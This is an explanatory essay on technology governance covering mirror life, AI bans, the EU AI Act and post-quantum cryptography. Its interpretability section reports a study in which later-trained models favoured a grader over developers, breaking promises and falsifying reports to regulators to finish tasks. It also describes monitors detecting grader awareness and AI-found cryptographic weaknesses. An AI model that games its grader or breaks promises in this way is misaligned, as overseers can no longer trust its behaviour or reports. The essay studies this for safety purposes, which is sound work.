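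In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science against creating mirror life. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use mainly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems might not recognise it and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. Some of the 38 had wanted to make such a cell, but the group recommended that nobody attempt it or fund it unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe.

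The 38 scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, so little would be lost by stopping now. No company sells them and no patient depends on them. The scientists gave a specific warning while control was still easy, which Collingridge thought would seldom happen. Other scientists reply that a mirror bacterium might starve, since most available food would have the wrong handedness. They also worry that a broad ban would stop research on mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce and may make longer-lasting medicines. The 38 did not want to stop that research, but somebody still has to decide at which step work towards a living mirror cell should stop.

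### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. It had not become law by early December. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

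The argument for a ban is that an error with advanced AI could kill everyone, in which case a rule that waits for evidence of harm would be useless. But a ban would give up the benefits the technology might bring, and a ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue.

A ban is also hard to write. *Reason* argues that this bill would criminalise AI that people already use. A narrower definition might not help developers, who often learn what a model can do only after training it. Matthijs Maas, whose book on global AI governance Chesterman discusses in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), doubts that governments can ban AI techniques, partly because the same technique has both harmful and harmless uses. Bans on particular uses, such as AI in the command of nuclear weapons, seem to be gaining more support. Chesterman thinks the world most needs a red line against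 AI that people cannot control or contain.

In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Such a law would have to specify how much AI help is allowed, because AI already does much of the work at leading developers. Faisal describes a milder proposal from Amodei, under which developers would wait a set number of days after training a new internal model before using it for AI research. In late November, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI that improves itself.

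### The pacing problem

Lawyers and political scientists call the growing gap between rapid technological change and slower legal and institutional change the "pacing problem". The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and the draft barely covered general-purpose models. Legislators had to add rules for them during the negotiations, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

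Many of the Act's duties concern high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who can borrow money. Companies will have to manage the risks, keep records and make sure that people can oversee the system. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them with an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. According to Liu, they now apply from 2 December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Act was proposed. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

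The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Ojanen and colleagues see the amendment as deregulation in response to growing geopolitical competition. Both explanations have some merit. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what the law required, and Carvão and colleagues warn that detailed rules can fix early assumptions in law. But until the duties start, the Act does little for someone rejected for a job because of faulty software. Liu counts a response as substantive only if it changes an enforceable duty or delivers real help, and by that measure Europe's response to high-risk AI is still incomplete.

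The experts Ojanen and colleagues surveyed in 2024 agreed that enforcement would matter more than technical details to whether European AI rules lasted. The postponement supports their view, since the Act's definition of a high-risk use has no effect while nobody has to comply.

The amendment also shows that legislators can move quickly. They passed it about eight months after the Commission proposed it. They added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. The harm from those apps was obvious, and few companies wanted to defend them.

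Legislators could make laws easier to correct, as Collingridge wanted technologies to be. They could write the goal into the law, let a regulator update the thresholds and tests, and set a date when the rules expire unless the legislature renews them. But a regulator who can quickly tighten a rule can also quickly loosen it, so companies have good reason to keep lobbying.

### The Manchester Compact

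Even a fast and competent government has little control over models that companies train abroad. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", which is so far only a proposal. The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

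Chesterman reports that most international agreements on AI are not binding. In 2024 the United Nations found that only seven countries had joined all seven of the most important ones, and about a hundred had joined none. Chesterman thinks major changes to international institutions usually require a crisis, though governments sometimes act quickly without a war, as they did with the Montreal Protocol.

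What an agreement would have to verify depends on what governments promise.

| Promise | What other countries would have to check |
|---|---|
| Disclose serious incidents | Whether developers' records contain incidents they did not report |
| Allow independent checks | Whether assessors see what they need and can publish what they find |
| Keep humans in control | Whether someone can stop each system, and whether the stop works |
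| Train no model above a set limit | Where the advanced chips are and what they are computing |
| Keep AI from building better AI | How researchers use models inside each company |

A limit on training looks easier to check than a limit on how a company uses AI internally, because large data centres are hard to hide. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and a developer keeps it 40% busy for 100 days, training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 chips. Training with 10^25 operations takes about 2,900 chips, and with 10^24 only about 290, which would fit in an ordinary building.

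Kaplan's figures therefore count against agreements that rely on finding large data centres, as backslashN argues. One such agreement is Plan A, an imagined deal between the United States and China that Cotra (2026) discusses in *Total research transparency would be nice*. Each country could see all of the other's AI research, and the two would discuss anything either objected to and perhaps agree to ban it. This would let people learn things much sooner. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips a model needs, so once they were published, someone with a small, unmonitored data centre could use them too.

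According to Business Quarter, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. This order makes sense for limits on training, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China and a British limit would hardly affect them. Incident reporting does not have to wait, because Britain could require every company that sells AI there to tell the government within days if one of its agents breaks into a British system, whether or not any other country signs the compact.

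## Which kinds of research could close the gap?

A law can make a company report what it knows, but often the company doesn't know enough, so someone has to do research. Researchers can study what a technology does to people and institutions, find out how the technology itself works, or build protections against it before anyone needs them.

### Experiments on technologies that don't exist yet

Psychologists usually study a technology's effects after people have started using it. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes simulating a future technology, assigning volunteers at random to different versions of it, and measuring what they do. The paper presents this method as one way out of the Collingridge dilemma, because the results would arrive while the technology was still easy to change.

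Suppose researchers in 2015 had wanted to know whether doctors would stop reading patients' full records once AI summarised them. No model could yet do this well, but the researchers could have had people secretly write the summaries instead. They could have randomly assigned 200 doctors to two groups and given each doctor twenty summaries. One group's summaries would all be perfect, while the other group's third summary would contain an obvious mistake. The twenty-first summary would leave out a drug, and the researchers could count how many doctors in each group opened the full record and noticed.

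Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz technique. They have used it to give volunteers a robot boss that blinked and moved its neck automatically while experimenters watched through cameras and chose its replies. Other studies have used written descriptions, mock apps or virtual reality.

Starting in 2016, Rahwan and colleagues asked people what a self-driving car should do if it could not avoid killing someone. People wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but they preferred to buy one that protected its passengers. An online version, the Moral Machine, collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world. In other experiments about a decade ago, people who played cooperation games with software agents cooperated less with a cooperative one than with a human, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. That finding matters more now that companies use AI agents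 to deal with customers.

Rahwan and colleagues identify three threats to the validity of such experiments. First, volunteers may not behave as future users will. People predict their own feelings badly even in familiar situations, and doctors may check more carefully in a study than on their tenth night shift in a row. Second, the real technology may differ from the simulated one. About 20 years ago, researchers asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve their minds, but nanotechnology did not develop in that direction. Third, society may change in the meantime. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, made people more willing to accept robots as carers.

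More realistic simulations help only with the first threat. To limit the other two, Rahwan and colleagues advise researchers to study technologies that already exist as small prototypes, effects that appear quickly, and changes of moderate size. They recommend studying particular uses of AI, such as deciding which patients to treat first, rather than its most ambitious, civilisation-changing scenarios.

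That advice is sensible, but it excludes many of the effects people most need to foresee. A driving simulator might have shown that people drive more boldly with anti-lock brakes, but no behavioural experiment could have revealed mesothelioma or the ozone hole, because those harms did not depend on how anyone behaved. A week in a laboratory also could not show what happens to a hospital whose junior doctors have not written a summary for twenty years.

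Researchers also have to think of the right question. When self-driving taxis came to San Francisco, one of the first public disputes was about taxis getting in the way of fire engines, a problem that the experiments on fatal choices had not covered.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability research tries to establish what a neural network represents internally and how it reaches its answers. Neither the answers nor the model's own explanations reliably show this. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a small Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. The model gave the right answer, but when asked how it had done this, it wrongly said it had carried the one, as children learn to do at school. Lindsey and colleagues also reported that their methods gave a satisfying account for only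 about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A common tool is the probe, which can test whether a model distinguishes tasks that are easy to cheat on from tasks that are not. Researchers run the model on many tasks of both kinds, record its internal numbers, and look for a weighted sum of those numbers that is high for one kind and low for the other. If the sum also sorts new tasks correctly, the network contains information that distinguishes the two kinds.

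The model may still not use that information. Researchers check this by steering, in which they add or subtract the pattern while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic found with such tools in two recent models. Probes showed that Claude Fable 5 distinguished tasks that were easier to cheat on from other tasks. Steering it away from its representation of the grader, the program that scores its work, changed its behaviour and lowered its scores in training, so the model had been using that representation. A monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the instructions did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

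It is hard to know how often the model was aware of a grader, because the estimate depends on what share of those episodes the monitor catches. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 2% of the episodes in which the model has no grader in mind. If it catches half of the episodes in which the model does, their true share is about 6%, but if it catches only a fifth, the share is about 17%.

By late 2026, researchers can detect some of what a model represents and sometimes show that it affects behaviour, but they cannot yet search a large model for everything that might matter. A probe for whether a model is aware of graders detects only that awareness, so a clean result does not rule out a dangerous tendency that nobody thought to look for.

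### Do models learn to please their graders?

Researchers can also learn how a model works by changing what it believes and watching what it does. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this to study a possible side effect of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, instead of learning to do what its developers want. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from behaviour alone which the model has learned.

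The researchers therefore made models believe that the grader and the developers wanted different things. Stating this in the instructions might have failed, because a capable model could disbelieve it or take it for a test. Instead, they trained the model further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and style guides. These said, for example, that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leaders preferred double ones. A second copy of the model got documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy used more single quotes than the second, it was following the grader's preference.

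The experiments always described two opposed preferences because of a problem in early trials that described only one. In those trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that EU law favoured a certain style and inferred that the leaders must favour it too.

The main experiment used four stages from one training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The researchers tested all six pairings of four possible authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and EU law) on three harmless questions of coding style, in both directions. This required 36 separately trained models for each stage, or 144 in all. Across 14 programming tests, models from later stages sided with the grader more often when it was one of the two authorities. Choices between the other authorities changed little, which suggests that the later models had not simply become better at absorbing documents.

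In a second experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
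| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leaders as preferring the opposite. The late model therefore usually broke its promise even though it had learned that its developers wanted honesty. The pattern was similar in a test where the model had to falsify reports to regulators to complete its task.

When both models believed the grader rewarded honesty, the late model broke its promise 9% of the time and the early model 24%. A tester who saw only those results would have thought the late model was more trustworthy.

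To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please, but the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader in three of four tests. They also examined two models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks through training by Redwood Research. On one question of style, the grader's average influence rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the first model after that training, and from 2 to 15 in the second.

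The study has important limits. It followed a single training run, on mostly short and simple tasks, and the increase was smaller and less certain in two of the four main tests. The version of o3 that OpenAI released also had safety training, so it may have behaved differently. The extra documents could have changed the models in unintended ways. The researchers also had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked, so finding nothing in a new model might mean only that the documents had failed. Future models may also detect planted beliefs.

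The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's tendency to seek its grader's approval, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens. The study also appeared late, fifteen months after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025.

### Protection before danger

People can prepare for a technology to go wrong even if they do not fully understand it. In a 2002 paper on threats to human existence, Bostrom called one strategy for this "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that protection arrives first. He doubted that a permanent ban would hold when many countries could develop a technology, but thought that people could still influence the order in which technologies arrived. In biology, that would mean promoting vaccines, drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

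Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and protection against it in 15, and each year between the two carries a 2% chance of disaster. The chance of disaster over those five years is about 10%. If funders bring the protection forward by three years and governments delay the technology by two, the unprotected period disappears. Slowing all research to half its speed would make things worse, because the technology would arrive in 20 years and the protection in 30, and ten unprotected years carry an 18% chance of disaster. A delay would help only if people used it to work on protection.

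In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into advice for governments and research funders. They pointed out that responsible innovation mostly tries to shape one technology at a time, although one technology can often reduce the risk from another. They distinguished three ways a technology can do this.

| Kind of technology | How it reduces risk | An example | A possible example for AI |
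|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Changes the dangerous technology itself | A filter on a factory chimney | Training that makes a model more honest |
| Defensive | Protects people from outside | A vaccine against a virus that someone might release | Software repairs that block AI-assisted attacks |
| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Wind power in place of coal | A model that can only design proteins, in place of a general one |

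### The unfinished switch to new cryptography

Cryptography offers a recent test of this strategy. Banks, websites and phones protect data using mathematical problems that are easy to set and hard to solve, such as finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very long number. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve such problems quickly, although nobody could build one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for replacements in 2016 and published the first finished "post-quantum" standards in 2024.

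Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's new standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

The companies did not name the algorithms. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. But Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the warning.

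The protection was therefore ready before the danger, but many organisations had not finished adopting it. A presidential order earlier in 2026 had moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching several years from now, but have brought this forward to the first half of 2027. Cloudflare (2026) has moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027.

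GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that 73% of human connections to Cloudflare's network already use post-quantum protection for their encryption keys. Those connections still use the old kind of certificate to prove a website's identity. It made sense to upgrade the keys first because someone who learns to break the old keys in 2035 could read messages recorded today, while a forged certificate can deceive only people who connect after the forgery.

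The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for when this is a problem. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the number of years the switch will take, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old system. Some data will become readable too early if

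*x* + *y* > *z*

If a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years, switching to new encryption takes 4 years, and the old encryption is broken in 15 years, then a record sent just before the switch would need to stay secret until year 24. It would become readable nine years too soon, and the hospital could do nothing after sending it to prevent that.

The new standards may not last either. On 16 November, Anthropic gave several cryptographers AI-assisted results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's main standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, says the new attack needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than older attacks, which were already impractical. But the attack implies that scaling up these systems in a certain way would add much less security than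 experts had believed. The group expects someone to improve the attack soon. Anthropic told users it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

### Protective research can help attackers

Research on protecting against a danger can also bring it about sooner. People who test a code for weaknesses may find a way to break it, and a developer who understands a model better may be able to build a more powerful one.

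In the example with a five-year unprotected period, suppose a project brings protection forward by two years but also brings the danger forward by six months. The period shrinks to three and a half years, so the project is worthwhile. If the project instead brought the danger forward by three years, the period would grow to six. Funders therefore have to ask whether a project speeds up protection more than it speeds up the danger. An air filter that removes viruses is of almost no use to an attacker, but a study of how to make a virus more infectious may help one a great deal.

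Anthropic and OpenAI defend their tests by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her argument, since a third group could presumably do the same. But the argument is convincing only if defenders get a useful head start. They did in this case, because the companies told the US government first and a replacement already existed.

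Developers can also control who benefits first. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September, OpenAI planned to limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first. Because of this secrecy, most cryptographers cannot check the findings or work out which systems to repair first, although British officials have confirmed that the problem is real.

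### Choosing the right order without foresight

A second objection, which goes back to Collingridge, is that speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones requires knowing early on which is which. In 1930, an official following this strategy would have promoted CFCs as a safer substitute for toxic refrigerants, decades before they were found to damage the ozone layer.

Cryptographers have also chosen badly. In 2022, two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for the new standards that had survived years of study, with an attack that took about an hour on an ordinary computer. Governments prepared the new standards for quantum computers, but the first urgent reason to adopt them came from AI. The standards still helped because they rest on different mathematics from the systems they replace. That was partly luck, because if AI had found a practical attack on lattices first, organisations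 that had switched early might have been worse off.

People can prepare without predicting exactly what will go wrong. To prepare for these weaknesses, cryptographers only needed to take seriously the possibility that the mathematics behind most of the internet might fail. CIRG recommends continuing the switch to the new methods, designing systems so that a broken scheme is quick to replace, and developing more standards based on different ideas. It also encourages combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that data stay secret unless both fail. These measures apply Collingridge's idea of correctability and would help against a flaw in either the old methods or the new ones.

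Early testing also helps. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July, researchers using Claude significantly weakened HAWK, another candidate for post-quantum use. The discovery did little harm because no system in everyday use relied on HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, as long as some problems remain hard, because the world is still choosing new codes.

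These replies work less well for dangers that have no known defence. Engineers can replace a broken code, but nobody has a tested substitute for human oversight of a model more capable than its overseers. Funders can still support work that would be useful in many scenarios, such as better monitoring, but they can't be sure it will be enough.

### Can AI do the research?

If AI speeds up the development of technology, it might speed up these kinds of research too. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research.

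But more of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown than said it had shrunk. They also wanted more help checking AI's output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones. The time savings are the scientists' own estimates, and programmers in METR's 2025 experiment thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Most of Codreanu's team also worked for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI. The finding about backlogs is more credible in that respect, because it doesn't make AI look better.

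OpenAI's researchers found a similar need for human attention. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. The scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed greater expertise.

Science can speed up even as its backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month, tests all ten, and finds that one works. With AI it has thirty ideas but can test only twelve, so the backlog grows by eighteen a month. If it picks the twelve at random, it will find about 1.2 that work. If AI also helps it choose, and a third of the tested ideas succeed, it will find four. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) makes this hopeful case, arguing that AI can use earlier results to design better experiments, even where physical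 experiments limit the pace of research. The laboratory still has to run the experiments to learn whether the choices were good.

How much AI can help therefore depends largely on how easily people can check the result. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can test the attack on HAWK by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys. A subtler result may need a formal proof that a computer can check. Even then, an expert often has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it does.

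Interpretability lies in between. Researchers can run its experiments entirely on computers, so AI agents could try thousands of ideas, but telling whether an explanation of a model is correct is much harder. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that a model that has learned to please its grader might produce safety research that looks convincing whether or not it is true. Reviewers with a long backlog would have little time to find the mistakes.

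AI helps least with research on slow effects on people. It can design a study of junior doctors and analyse the data in an afternoon, but the doctors still take years to gain or lose their skills.

Work on more capable AI is often easy to check, because a program can score a new model on thousands of tasks overnight. AI may therefore speed up development more than understanding, and widen the gap that researchers hope it will close. To counter this, funders could pay for more long trials, laboratory time and independent experts, all of which are scarce. AI companies could share more of the checks they run. CIRG asks them to publish which cryptographic systems resisted their models' attacks and how much effort went into the attacks, so that other researchers need not repeat the work.
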